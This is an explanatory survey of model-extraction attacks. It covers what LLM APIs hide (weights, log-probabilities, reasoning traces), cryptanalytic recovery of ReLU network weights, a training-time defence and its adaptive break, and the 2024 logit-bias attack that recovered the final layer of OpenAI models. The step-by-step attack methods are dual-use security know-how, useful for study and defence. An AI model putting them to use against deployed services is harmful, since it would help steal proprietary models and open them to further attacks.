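# Hiding an AI Model's Weights and Reasoning from People Who Can Query It

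## What users of a deployed model can see and what its owner hides

Model extraction means using a model's answers to queries to recover its parameters or copy its behaviour. It matters for language models because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends text back. Customers don't see the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what it computes. They also don't see its architecture, the plan by which those numbers combine. Since reasoning models appeared, owners have also withheld the text that a model writes while it works on a problem.

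A model's owner cannot hide its internal parts completely, because every answer depends on them and carries some information about them. In 2024 researchers recovered the last layer of commercial models through their APIs, and in 2026 Anthropic faced organised campaigns to copy its Claude models. How much an outsider can recover or copy depends a good deal on which of the model's intermediate results the API returns.

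### From text to the next token

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiments in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through 28 layers, which revise each list based on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the list for the current position is called the hidden state, and the model chooses the next token from that list alone. The length of the list, called the hidden dimension, is 1,024 for Qwen3-0.6B.

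The final layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It holds a row of 1,024 weights for each token. The model multiplies each weight in the row by the matching entry in the hidden state and adds up the results to get that token's logit. Because all 151,936 logits are computed from the same 1,024 entries, they cannot all vary independently, and the 2024 attack made use of this.

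Logits can be any size and sign. To turn them into probabilities the model applies the softmax function, which for a token *v* with logit *z(v)* is

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, describe the usual sequence: divide the logits by a "temperature" (a low one favours the likeliest tokens), convert them to probabilities, discard all but the top candidates, rescale the rest so that they again add up to one, and draw. The model appends the chosen token to the text and starts over.

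Some APIs return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example in which Google's Gemini labels a lukewarm restaurant review. "Neutral" gets −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows that a token's log-probability is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token at that position, so someone who sees the log-probabilities knows the logits up to one unknown constant. In this example, "Neutral" leads "Positive" by 4.80 in both log-probabilities and logits.

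### Reasoning traces

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning trace. The model may restate the question, try an approach, check a result and abandon what fails. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and the model reads the earlier ones when it chooses the next, so the answer depends on the trace. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

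The owner's server separates the reasoning trace from the answer and controls what the user receives. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the most interesting new feature was a class of tokens that customers paid for but could not see. All three large providers now offer a summary of the reasoning instead of the trace. In Anthropic's guide to the feature, *Thinking*, the summary for a request to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 has three lines of division and the result, 21. A different model from the one answering the question writes these summaries, and no setting returns the original text.

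### What an API may return

| The API returns | The user learns | The user does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | The logit or probability of every token in the vocabulary | The weights and the hidden state, at least directly |
| Top few log-probabilities | The probabilities of the likeliest tokens, often up to 20 | How the remaining probability is spread |
| Label only | Which category won | By how much, and over what |
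| Text only | Which tokens the sampler drew | Every probability behind the draw |
| Reasoning summary | The main steps, in another model's words | The actual wording, and whatever the summary leaves out |
| Token counts | How long the trace was | Anything it contained |

An observer learns more from each answer when it comes with scores. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes copying a classifier from its labels alone as still possible but requiring more queries. Users of a text-only API also need more queries. By asking one question a hundred times and counting the answers, a user can estimate a probability near 90% to within about three percentage points, whereas a log-probability would give it exactly in one call.

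An API that returns only the highest-scoring tokens hides less if it gives their true log-probabilities instead of raw logits. If it shows only the 20 highest raw logits, the user does not know the sum in the softmax formula, so the hidden tokens together might hold almost no probability, or might all be tied with the lowest visible score. Nie and colleagues calculated that, on a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained for mathematics, the hidden tokens would hold 91% of the total on average if they were all tied. Log-probabilities remove most of this uncertainty, because the user can add up the visible probabilities and subtract the result from one to find the hidden share, which averaged 17.6%.

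Commercial APIs have been moving toward returning only text. None of the services that Liu and colleagues compared returns full scores. They report that GPT-4 and Gemini return the top 20 probabilities, Microsoft's Azure version of OpenAI's API returns the top five, and GPT-5 and Claude return none. The Gemini figure is out of date for newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why the feature had stopped working and was told that models in the 3.X series intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

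OpenAI's position is less clear. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quote an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, yet some of their requests succeeded. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, GPT-5.2 failed on a request for two, and one developer eventually got 20 from GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues' entry of "none" for GPT-5 is therefore too strong for its successors.

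The companies treat reasoning more uniformly. OpenAI and Google include a summary of it (a "thought summary" in Google's documentation) only if the customer asks, and Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, by default return an empty field where the summary would go. All three companies also return an encrypted form of the reasoning, which the customer cannot read but sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it left off. All three charge for the full trace, so customers can usually tell roughly how long it is. In a sample reply from OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

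### The observer, and three things to obtain

The person trying to get past these limits is an ordinary paying user, who can send many carefully chosen queries, perhaps from many accounts. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker similarly, as someone with query access and a limited number of queries. An employee who steals the model file doesn't need the methods described here.

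A user who can query a model might want its parameters, the hidden reasoning text behind a particular answer, or a copy of its behaviour. Recovered parameters need not match the originals, because two networks with different weights can be functionally equivalent, giving the same output on every input. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but they think partial recovery is feasible and can be useful to an attacker. The usual way to copy behaviour is distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies do this openly with their own models to get smaller and cheaper ones. An outsider sends prompts to the target, stores the answers, and adjusts the student until its answers to the same prompts are close to the target's.

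An attacker can copy a model's behaviour, learn some of its weights, or recover a reasoning trace without getting the other two. Suppose a baker buys a rival's bread every day for a month and adjusts his own dough until customers cannot tell the loaves apart. He has copied the bread but still does not know the recipe, and his own may be quite different. If he then learns the exact oven temperature, he has one line of the real recipe, but he cannot bake a loaf from it. If he instead finds the page on which his rival worked out how to rescue a batch that had risen too fast, it explains that morning's bread and leaves out nearly everything else. The separation is not perfect, because the whole recipe would give him the bread, just as a full set of weights would give an attacker the behaviour and a model that writes its own reasoning traces. No one has recovered the full weights of a large commercial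 model by querying it.

Nie and colleagues measured the gap between matching a model's scores and acquiring its skill. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on a standard test, GSM8K, from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to pass that gain on to a student, a copy of the original model. Distillation from the top few scores recovered 12% of the gain. Distillation from the full scores recovered 56%, even though the student's next-token probabilities had closed 99% of the distance to the teacher's. Training on text that the teacher generated recovered 96%. A student trained on the top scores for unrelated text recovered 28%, even though its probabilities ended further from the teacher's than those of a baseline that had no exposure to the teacher.

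The generated text was the most useful material, probably because it showed the teacher solving problems from start to finish, while the scores covered only positions inside the prompts. The percentages will not carry over to an outsider copying Claude or GPT, because this model was very small and the student had a head start from sharing its teacher's ancestry. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on hiding scores, since every API has to return text in some form. But the text here consisted of worked solutions, and the owners of reasoning models now hide the working.

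### Why owners hide these things

A frontier model is expensive to train, and Zhao and colleagues say that developers usually sell access and keep the model itself to protect that investment. They also report allegations that some developers have built competitive models cheaply by distilling other companies' products. The companies concerned dispute some of these allegations. Reasoning traces are especially valuable to someone copying a model, because DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in 2025 that a student model can learn to reason by training on written-out reasoning, without access to logits.

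A copy also makes further attacks easier. Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that an extracted model can help an attacker recover training data or construct inputs that make the original misbehave. The attacker can test as many inputs as he likes on his own machine, unobserved, and send only the successful ones to the real service.

A model's owner may also want to hide reasoning text because of what it might contain. OpenAI has nothing to protect by hiding the traces of its gpt-oss models, since it has published the weights and left the traces readable. Yet its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the traces to end users, because they may include harmful material or reveal information the developer meant to keep private, such as the model's instructions. A trace produced while a model works on a customer's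 files could similarly repeat their contents.

The companies say little about how these motives rank for their closed models. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only summaries "for safety", and Anthropic cites "preventing misuse". Neither phrase makes clear whether the concern is copying. Several of Anthropic's models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction", which suggests that copying is at least part of Anthropic's concern.

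### What hiding costs users and outside researchers

Log-probabilities had legitimate uses. Dong's guide recommends them for sending doubtful classifications to a human, accepting an answer only above a chosen level of confidence, and checking whether an answer rests on the documents supplied with the question. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had lost access to them asked what else could serve as a confidence score. Repeated sampling can provide one, but each additional sample costs money.

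Customers also pay for hidden reasoning, though they cannot inspect it. OpenAI warns that a model may use up its token limit before it writes any visible answer, in which case the customer is still charged. It suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, looked for the model's reasoning in the logs that Anthropic's coding tool had saved on his computer, but found only a 600-character signature and no text.

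When a model's reasoning is shown only as a summary, outside researchers lose a way of checking the model. They cannot tell if the summary leaves out a step, and a study of how the model reasons becomes partly a study of the model that summarises it. Limits on API access also make measurement harder. Liu and colleagues estimate how readily a model will repeat protected passages from its training data from where the correct next token ranks among the model's probabilities. They assume an auditor can see the top probabilities and control the sampling settings. According to their comparison, Claude's API has never shown these probabilities, and Anthropic now rejects any temperature other than the default on its recent models.

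## Small neural networks whose weights were recovered from their outputs

Researchers have recovered the full weights of some small neural networks by querying them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes recovering a network of about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The network was trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images of 784 brightness values each. For any set of 784 brightness values, the copy's output was within about 0.00000003 of the original's.

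Their attack works on networks made of ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. If the total t is positive, the unit outputs t, and otherwise it outputs zero, which is written ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Units in the first layer take the network's input, and units in each later layer take the outputs of the layer before. The final layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs without applying a ReLU. All the layers before it are called hidden layers.

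### Reading weights from bends in the output

A ReLU's output follows one straight line while the unit is off and another while it is on. Sums of straight lines are straight, so as the input moves, the network's output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches. The output bends at that point, and the attack works by finding and measuring these bends.

The network f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 6) + 1 has a single unit. An attacker who queries it at 0, 1, 3 and 4 receives 1, 1, 7 and 13. The output is flat between the first two points and has a slope of 6 between the last two. The attacker extends these two lines, y = 1 and y = 6x − 11, which meet at x = 2, where the unit switches on and the output bends. A larger network has many bends, so the attacker picks a random line through the input space and keeps halving it until he has a piece with only one bend.

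When there are several inputs, he also needs to know how the unit weighs them against each other. Suppose the network is g(x, y) = 2·ReLU(3x + 4y − 12) + 1, and he has found a bend at x = 0, y = 3. He chooses a direction and a small step ε, queries the bend and the points one step to either side of it, and computes

[g(one step forward) + g(one step back) − 2·g(at the bend)] / ε.

The calculation gives zero where the output is straight. At the bend it gives the change in slope, which is 6 in the x direction and 8 in the y direction, so the unit's weights on x and y are in the ratio 3 to 4. In a network with many units, the other units add nothing to the result, because none of them switches on or off between the three points.

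A unit with weights 3 and −4 would also produce 6 and 8. To find out whether the weights have the same sign, the attacker takes a step along both axes at once. He gets 14 if they do and 2 if they don't. The unit's total must be zero at the bend, which is at x = 0, y = 3, so if the weights are 3 and 4, the bias is −12.

He still does not know on which side of the bend the unit is on. In the one-unit example it is obvious, since the flat side must be the off side. In a full network, the other units add slopes of their own to both sides. For every x,

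2·ReLU(3x − 6) = 2·ReLU(6 − 3x) + 6x − 12,

so a unit facing the other way, together with a straight line supplied by the rest of the network, would produce the same output. Carlini and colleagues settled the signs by searching through the combinations. A layer of ten units has 1,024 of them, but a layer of 256 units has about 10 to the power of 77, which limited the attack to networks with few units.

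Once the attacker has the weights, biases and signs of the first layer, he can calculate its output for any input. He then "peels off" the layer, in Carlini and colleagues' phrase, and treats the second as if it were the first. The second layer is harder because he cannot choose its inputs freely. If a first-layer unit is off at a bend, it passes on zero, so the weight attached to it has no effect there. From one bend he might learn the first, second and fourth weights of a second-layer unit, and from another the first, second and fifth. If the weights that two sets share are in the same ratio, he concludes that both sets belong to the same unit and combines them. He continues until he has as many groups as the layer has units. For the final layer he only has to solve a set of linear equations, using answers he already has.

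### Networks that no query can tell apart

In the first example, the attacker learns that the bend is at 2 and that the slope beyond it is 6, but he cannot learn that the 6 came from multiplying 2 by 3. The network 1·ReLU(6x − 12) + 1 gives the same output for every x, as does (6/a)·ReLU(ax − 2a) + 1 for any positive number a. In any ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's output. This is called a symmetry. Another symmetry is that the 128 units of a layer can be shuffled without changing the output, if the next layer's weights are reordered to match.

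These symmetries do not hinder the attacker. If he recovers a unit at twice its true scale, the weights he then recovers for the next layer come out at half their true scale, and the errors cancel. The recovered network computes the same function as the target, though its weights are different. A negative multiplier does not cancel in this way, so the attacker has to get the signs right.

Because computers work with rounded numbers, Carlini and colleagues use a definition that allows for small errors. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if, for an input drawn from that set, |f(x) − g(x)| is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition also allows for weights that the attacker failed to recover. For example, a unit that stays off for every input the attacker can send never produces a bend, so he cannot find its weights, but the copy works equally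 well on those inputs without it.

### From linear models to eight layers

The earliest practical attacks came in 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues targeted models that companies offered through APIs. These included logistic regression models, which multiply each input by a weight, add the results and a bias, and convert the total into a probability. An attacker who sees the probability p can compute log(p / (1 − p)) to recover the total, so each query yields one linear equation in the weights and bias. For a model with ten inputs, eleven suitably chosen queries are enough to solve for the ten weights and the bias.

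By 2020 researchers had working attacks on networks with one or two hidden layers, but one of these attacks used tens to hundreds of millions of queries. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with two hidden layers and 210 parameters using about 66,000 queries, compared with four million for that earlier attack. Their deepest network had three hidden layers.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed the exponential search for signs. One of their techniques, the "neuron wiggle", shifts the input so that the unit being tested changes as much as possible. The change reaches the output on the unit's active side, but the ReLU blocks it on the inactive side. Other units interfere, so the attacker repeats the test at many bends and takes the majority result. They tried their techniques on a network with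 eight hidden layers of 256 units, about 1.2 million parameters, that classifies the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

The experiment behind that figure tested only the recovery of signs, though the figure is often taken as the size of the largest network anyone has extracted. The experiment started from weights that were already correct apart from their signs, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) ran sign recovery together with recovery of the unsigned weights and found that the unsigned weights were the bottleneck. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, they had not recovered the fourth layer after more than 36 hours. They also found that networks trained on random data were much faster to extract than networks trained on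 MNIST, so results on such networks can make the attack look easier than it is.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues traced the failure to two faults in the original method. The first was that it accepted wrong answers from bends that gave too few independent equations to determine the weights. For example, if only two first-layer units are on at a bend, the values in later layers can vary in at most two independent ways. If three second-layer units are on, the attacker then has three unknown weights and too few equations. In the fourth layer of one of their networks, only about 6% of the bends gave equations with a single solution. The new method keeps the whole set of possible solutions at each bend and looks for the overlap between sets from different bends, which made at least 90% of the fourth-layer bends usable. The second fault was that bends caused by deeper units could form groups that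 looked like units of the layer under attack, so they added tests to discard these groups.

With these repairs they extracted networks with eight hidden layers from start to finish, including the signs. They recovered almost all the weights, and across 73% of the input space the copies' output was within 0.036% of the original's. The networks were narrow, with eight units in each hidden layer. Judging by the layer sizes, the MNIST network had about 6,800 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network about 25,000, so the network extracted in 2020 was larger, though much shallower. The attack was also easier because the attacker knew the number and size of the layers, could send any list of numbers as input, and received the raw output of a network that computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

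### Extraction from labels alone

Two groups showed in 2024 that an attacker can extract weights even when an API returns only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", and so gives no slope to measure. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these methods. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and keeps halving the line between them until he reaches the boundary where the label changes, then follows that boundary. The boundary stays flat until a unit switches, because the scores change at a constant rate until then, so a fold in the boundary marks a place where a unit switched. Researchers call a point on such a fold a dual point.

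In a network with three inputs, the boundary is a sheet and the fold is a straight line across it. The inputs at which the unit switches form another sheet, which is flat and contains the fold. Many flat sheets contain the same line, so one fold is not enough to identify the right one. A second fold from the same unit, running in a different direction, identifies it, and the sheet's tilt gives the ratios between the unit's weights.

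A label chosen from ten classes carries at most about 3.3 bits of information, while a raw score can take up 64 bits. Labels also cannot determine the output layer's weights, even up to the usual rescaling, because doubling every score or adding the same amount to all of them never changes which is highest. A label-only attacker can at best recover a network that always chooses the same label as the original. According to Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, no earlier attack had efficiently got past the third hidden layer in any setting. The only report of recovering a fourth layer came from a label-only attack on a single network that happened to avoid the usual difficulties.

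### Unknown architectures, image networks and assisted reconstruction

All these attacks depended on knowing the architecture, because the attacker needs the number of units in a layer to decide how many groups of bends to keep. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, found that he can work out the architecture during the attack. He guesses that the layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and partly runs the attack for each guess. If he guesses ten when the layer has eight units, the weights he recovers for the next layer end in exactly two zeros, because the last two places correspond to no real units. With access to raw outputs, Shen and colleagues fully extracted a range of fully connected ReLU networks (those in which each unit reads every output of the layer before), so hiding the architecture does not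 protect the weights of networks of this type.

Networks that process images usually have a more complicated design. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. Many such networks also pass on only the largest response in each neighbourhood. This step, called max pooling, creates a second kind of bend where two responses tie. Researchers had already extended the weight-recovery attacks to such networks when Liu, Ma and colleagues showed, in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), that the recovered weights also reveal the design. At each position the weights are zero outside the patch that the kernel covers, so the pattern of zeros gives the kernel's size and how far it moves at each step. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested,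 both from raw scores and from labels alone, and report that the attack needed only a few more queries than when the architecture was known.

Biswas and colleagues tried to rebuild whole networks from labels, but used more information than a real attacker would have. Their program read the target's gradients (how its outputs respond to small changes in the input), the outputs of its hidden units and the true weights of earlier layers. They disclose this and call the result assisted extraction. They recovered what weights they could, then fitted the rest of the copy to the target's labels.

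On the two smallest artificial networks that Biswas and colleagues tested, the copies chose the same label as the target for 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the copies agreed with the target 56.4% and 58.3% of the time, where guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10%. This was better than distillation alone, but modest for an attack that could read the target's weights. Agreement also didn't reliably show whether the recovered weights were right. When the sign search was prevented from reading the target's weights, it got more signs wrong, yet the finished copy still agreed with the target on most inputs.

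### A defence built into training

*Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) proposes what it describes as the first defence against these attacks, which is to train the units of a layer to resemble each other. Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce only its error on the task. The defence also reduces the sum of the squared differences between the weights of pairs of units, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much similarity counts relative to accuracy. The owner can apply this to the first layer alone, since an attacker must recover that layer before reaching later ones. The defence does not increase the time the network takes to answer queries.

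Similar units are supposed to switch together and spoil an attacker's measurement. Suppose a network computes 2·ReLU(3x + 4y − 12) + 5·ReLU(3x + 5y − 12). Both units switch at x = 4, y = 0. An attacker who probes there measures a change in slope of 21 in the x direction and 33 in the y direction. That is a ratio of 7 to 11, while the units' actual ratios are 3 to 4 and 3 to 5.

Making the units identical would not help, though. If both had weights 3 and 4, the attacker would measure 21 and 28, which are in the correct ratio, and he could replace the pair with a single unit without changing the network's output. Kurian and Aysu explain their defence with two identical units and call the resulting measurement incorrect, but their formula gives the correct ratio in that case. The defence can mislead an attacker only when units differ but switch within the same small step.

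They first measured how long the existing attack took on unprotected networks. The table gives some of their averages over four runs.

| Hidden layers × units in each | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | MNIST | 0.66 million | 14 minutes |
| 2 × 16 | MNIST | 1.2 million | 23 minutes |
| 8 × 16 | MNIST | 5.7 million | 3.1 hours |
| 2 × 64 | MNIST | 5.5 million | 1.8 hours |
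| 2 × 128 | Random data | 12 million | 4 hours |

These times probably cover only the first layer of each network. Kurian and Aysu list 12,560 parameters for every network with 16 units per layer, whether it has two hidden layers or eight, and 12,560 is the number of weights and biases in the first layer alone. That would also explain why they report about three hours for an eight-layer design on which Foerster and colleagues had failed to reach the fourth layer in 36 hours.

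With the defence in place, the attack did not succeed on any network within the 48-hour limit. The change in accuracy on MNIST ranged from a loss of 0.92% to a gain of 0.83%. The unprotected networks had accuracies of only 70% to 91%, which is low for MNIST, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a network that performs well would lose. For one network, Kurian and Aysu also calculated that the defence reduced the probability of a successful attack from 0.74 to 0.0017. This is the probability that a random input falls where two units are in different states. An attacker searches for the bends and measures there instead of relying on random inputs, so the figure probably overstates the protection.

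Kurian and Aysu tested only the existing attack, not one adapted to the defence. They acknowledge that the defence does not improve security in theory, because the number of queries the attack needs still grows only polynomially with the size of the network. In their university's announcement of the work (NC State, 2025), Aysu said that people trying to get around security measures eventually find a way.

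Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) then ran the missing test in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They first checked whether units in the protected networks switch together. At each bend that the attack found, they took small steps in 1,571 directions and counted how often two or more first-layer units switched. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, this never happened in any of six protected networks. With steps of 0.0001, it happened 15 times in about 300,000 tries on one network and never on the others. The attacker's measurements were therefore sound, because units almost never switched together at these step sizes.

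The attack had failed at the next stage, when it sorted the measurements by unit. The original program treated two measurements as coming from the same unit if about ten of their 784 weights matched after rescaling. Units trained to be similar can easily have ten matches by chance. In the protected network with 64 units per layer, the program made 50,074 false links between measurements and grouped all 64 units as one. Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares all the weights at once and also checks that the biases match. With the new rule, they recovered the weights of every first-layer unit in all six networks, up to scale and sign, where the original program had recovered none. The relative error was at most 0.0000002.

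Wu and colleagues stopped at the first layer, so they didn't extract a complete network. But Kurian and Aysu argued for protecting only the first layer on the grounds that an attacker could not get past it, and the adapted attack removes the obstacle they had observed. The 48-hour result seems to reflect a weakness in one program's sorting rule, which a small change fixed.

### Why the method stops short of language models

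In 2025 Kurian and Aysu wrote that no one had yet demonstrated these attacks on convolutional networks or large language models. Researchers have since demonstrated them on convolutional networks. Language models differ from both kinds of network attacked so far in ways that undermine almost every step of the attacks.

The attacker must be able to change the input by tiny amounts in any direction. Users of a language model send tokens, which are discrete. The numbers that represent a token inside the model could in principle change by 0.00001, but the API doesn't let users change them directly. Replacing one token with another is a large jump, and a great many units may change at once.

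The output of a language model also has no straight stretches against which a bend would stand out. Its attention layers mix information from earlier tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens themselves, calculated with the softmax function. This makes the output curve everywhere, so the three-point measurement would almost never come to zero. The units between the attention layers are usually not ReLUs either. Qwen3-0.6B, the small open model described earlier, uses a smooth curve instead. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the piecewise-linear activation was the only assumption fundamental to their attack, and that every state-of-the-art model of the time satisfied it. Liu, Ma and colleagues list several newer attacks on networks with other activation functions, so this may be the least durable of the obstacles.

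Rounding can also hide the change an attacker needs to measure. In the example with a bend at x = 2, a step of 0.00001 past the bend raises the output from 1 to 1.00006. Language models commonly run in 16-bit arithmetic, and in one widely used 16-bit format the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so the output would round back to 1. Attackers have used larger steps to make the change visible in rounded outputs, but a larger step is more likely to cross several bends. When Wu and colleagues increased the step to 0.001 on their protected network, about 3% of the measurements mixed two or more units. That network had 64 units per layer, whereas a language model has thousands.

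Qwen3-0.6B has about 600 million parameters, roughly 24,000 times as many as the larger of the two eight-layer networks that Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues extracted from start to finish. It also has 28 layers, and an attacker who recovers them in order carries errors forward. A single wrong sign in one layer typically ruins the recovery of the next. The final layer is the only part of a language model that an attacker can study without first recovering the earlier layers, because it is linear and directly produces the scores.

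## The final layer of OpenAI's and Google's language models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in API queries. They also found the hidden dimension of three more OpenAI models, including two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack, but only OpenAI gave permission for a test, and the paper reports no measurements of a Google model.

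Carlini had also worked on the 2020 attack on small networks, which starts at the input and recovers the layers in order, whereas the 2024 attack starts at the output. The 2024 attack relied on using two API features together, and both companies restricted that combination shortly before the paper came out in March 2024.

### Why the answers fit into a small space

The logits for a prompt p are

z = W · g(p),

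where g(p) is the hidden state, whose length is the hidden dimension h, and W is the final layer's table of weights. W has a row for every token but only h columns, so it is far taller than it is wide. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden dimensions of Meta's LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192.

The table shows a toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2.

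| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1, g = (3, 1) | Logit, prompt 2, g = (1, 2) | Logit, prompt 3, g = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| fox | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| owl | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For owl, the first prompt gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. An attacker sees only the logits, but he can notice that the third column equals the first plus twice the second, that fox is always the sum of cat and dog, and that owl is always twice cat minus dog. The model's answers therefore all lie in a plane within the four-dimensional space of possible logits. If the hidden dimension were 2,048, the attacker would need 2,048 independent answers, and every later answer would be a combination of those.

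### Recovering the hidden dimension and the weights

The attack has four steps, assuming for now that the API returns every logit:

1. The attacker sends random prompts, somewhat more of them than any plausible value of h, and puts the logits for each prompt in a column of a table Q.
2. He computes the singular values of Q, which measure how much the columns vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions.
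3. He sorts the singular values from largest to smallest and finds the biggest ratio between neighbours. The number of values before this drop is h.
4. He keeps the h directions before the drop and multiplies each by its singular value. The result is a table of the same shape as W.

For the toy model, the singular values are 15.1, 3.3 and 0, so h is 2. In a real model, rounding errors make the later values very small instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop.

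The table from the fourth step equals W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, G. In the toy model, the attacker could use the first two answers as the columns of his table. His row for cat would then be (3, 1) instead of (1, 0), and his row for dog (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). If he takes the hidden states for the three prompts to be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), he gets every logit right. For cat on the third prompt, for example, 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Building the table with singular values is more accurate because it uses all the answers.

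Carlini and colleagues prove that querying cannot recover W exactly, because the earlier layers could be changed to produce the attacker's hidden states instead of the true ones. But G is small compared with W, with about one million entries to W's 156 million or so in Qwen3-0.6B, the earlier example.

Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer, so an attacker could in principle narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which has about half as many unknowns. Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to do this. Their method needs about h²/2 answers and computation that grows with the sixth power of h, and they demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters. They also point out that companies often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, so only one choice of G should turn all the recovered weights into values that this format allows. However, no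 efficient general method for finding that G is known.

### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the attack on models whose weights they could inspect.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
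| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error after they used the true weights to find the best G, which a real attacker could not do. Random weights would give an error of about 0.02, which is 30 to 700 times as large as the errors in that column.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper (2024), the researchers attribute the missing dimension in Pythia 1.4B to the way the model normalises its hidden state. That may be right, but Pythia 6.9B uses the same kind of normalisation and gave the full 4,096 dimensions. A difference of one is also within the margin of one or two that the paper puts on every figure.

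Carlini and colleagues examined GPT-2 Small's hidden states on 10,000 queries and found only 757 distinct directions at the model's usual precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 of the model's dimensions appeared, but a dozen or so were far weaker than the rest. So the attack had correctly measured how many dimensions the model effectively uses.

An attacker can use the same data to tell which kind of normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm, one common kind, subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed list of numbers, which restores it. If the attacker subtracts the average of the model's answers from each one, the fixed list cancels out and the measured dimension falls by one. The dimension doesn't fall with RMSNorm, the other common kind. Carlini and colleagues saw the drop in ada and babbage, so both use LayerNorm.

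### Getting every logit from five log-probabilities

No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias parameter also let customers add any number from −100 to 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. Customers used this to block a word or limit the answer to a few options, but an attacker could use it to push any token into the top five.

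Suppose he adds a bias B to token i and leaves the likeliest token, R, alone. Let S be the sum in the softmax formula. It depends on the bias, but within one query it is the same for both tokens, so the API returns

y_i = z_i + B − log S

y_R = z_R − log S.

Subtracting the first line from the second removes S:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

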